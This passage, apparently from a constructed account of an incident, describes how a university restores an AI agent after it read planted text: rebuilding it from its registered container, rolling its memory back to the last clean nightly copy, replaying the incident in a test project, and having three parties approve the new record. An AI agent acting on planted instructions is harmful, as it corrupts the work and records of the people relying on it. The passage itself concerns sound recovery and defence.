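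Before restarting the agent, the university rebuilds it from the registered container and restores the last nightly copy of its memory made before it read the planted text. The agent loses everything it learned after that copy, so the scientist has to add the valid results back from the facilities' records. The investigators then replay the incident in the test project to check that the new limits would have stopped it. Because the university has replaced the agent's memory, A, B and C must each accept the new version of the agent's record before work resumes. C may be ready the same evening, while B waits until its floor coordinator is back on Monday.
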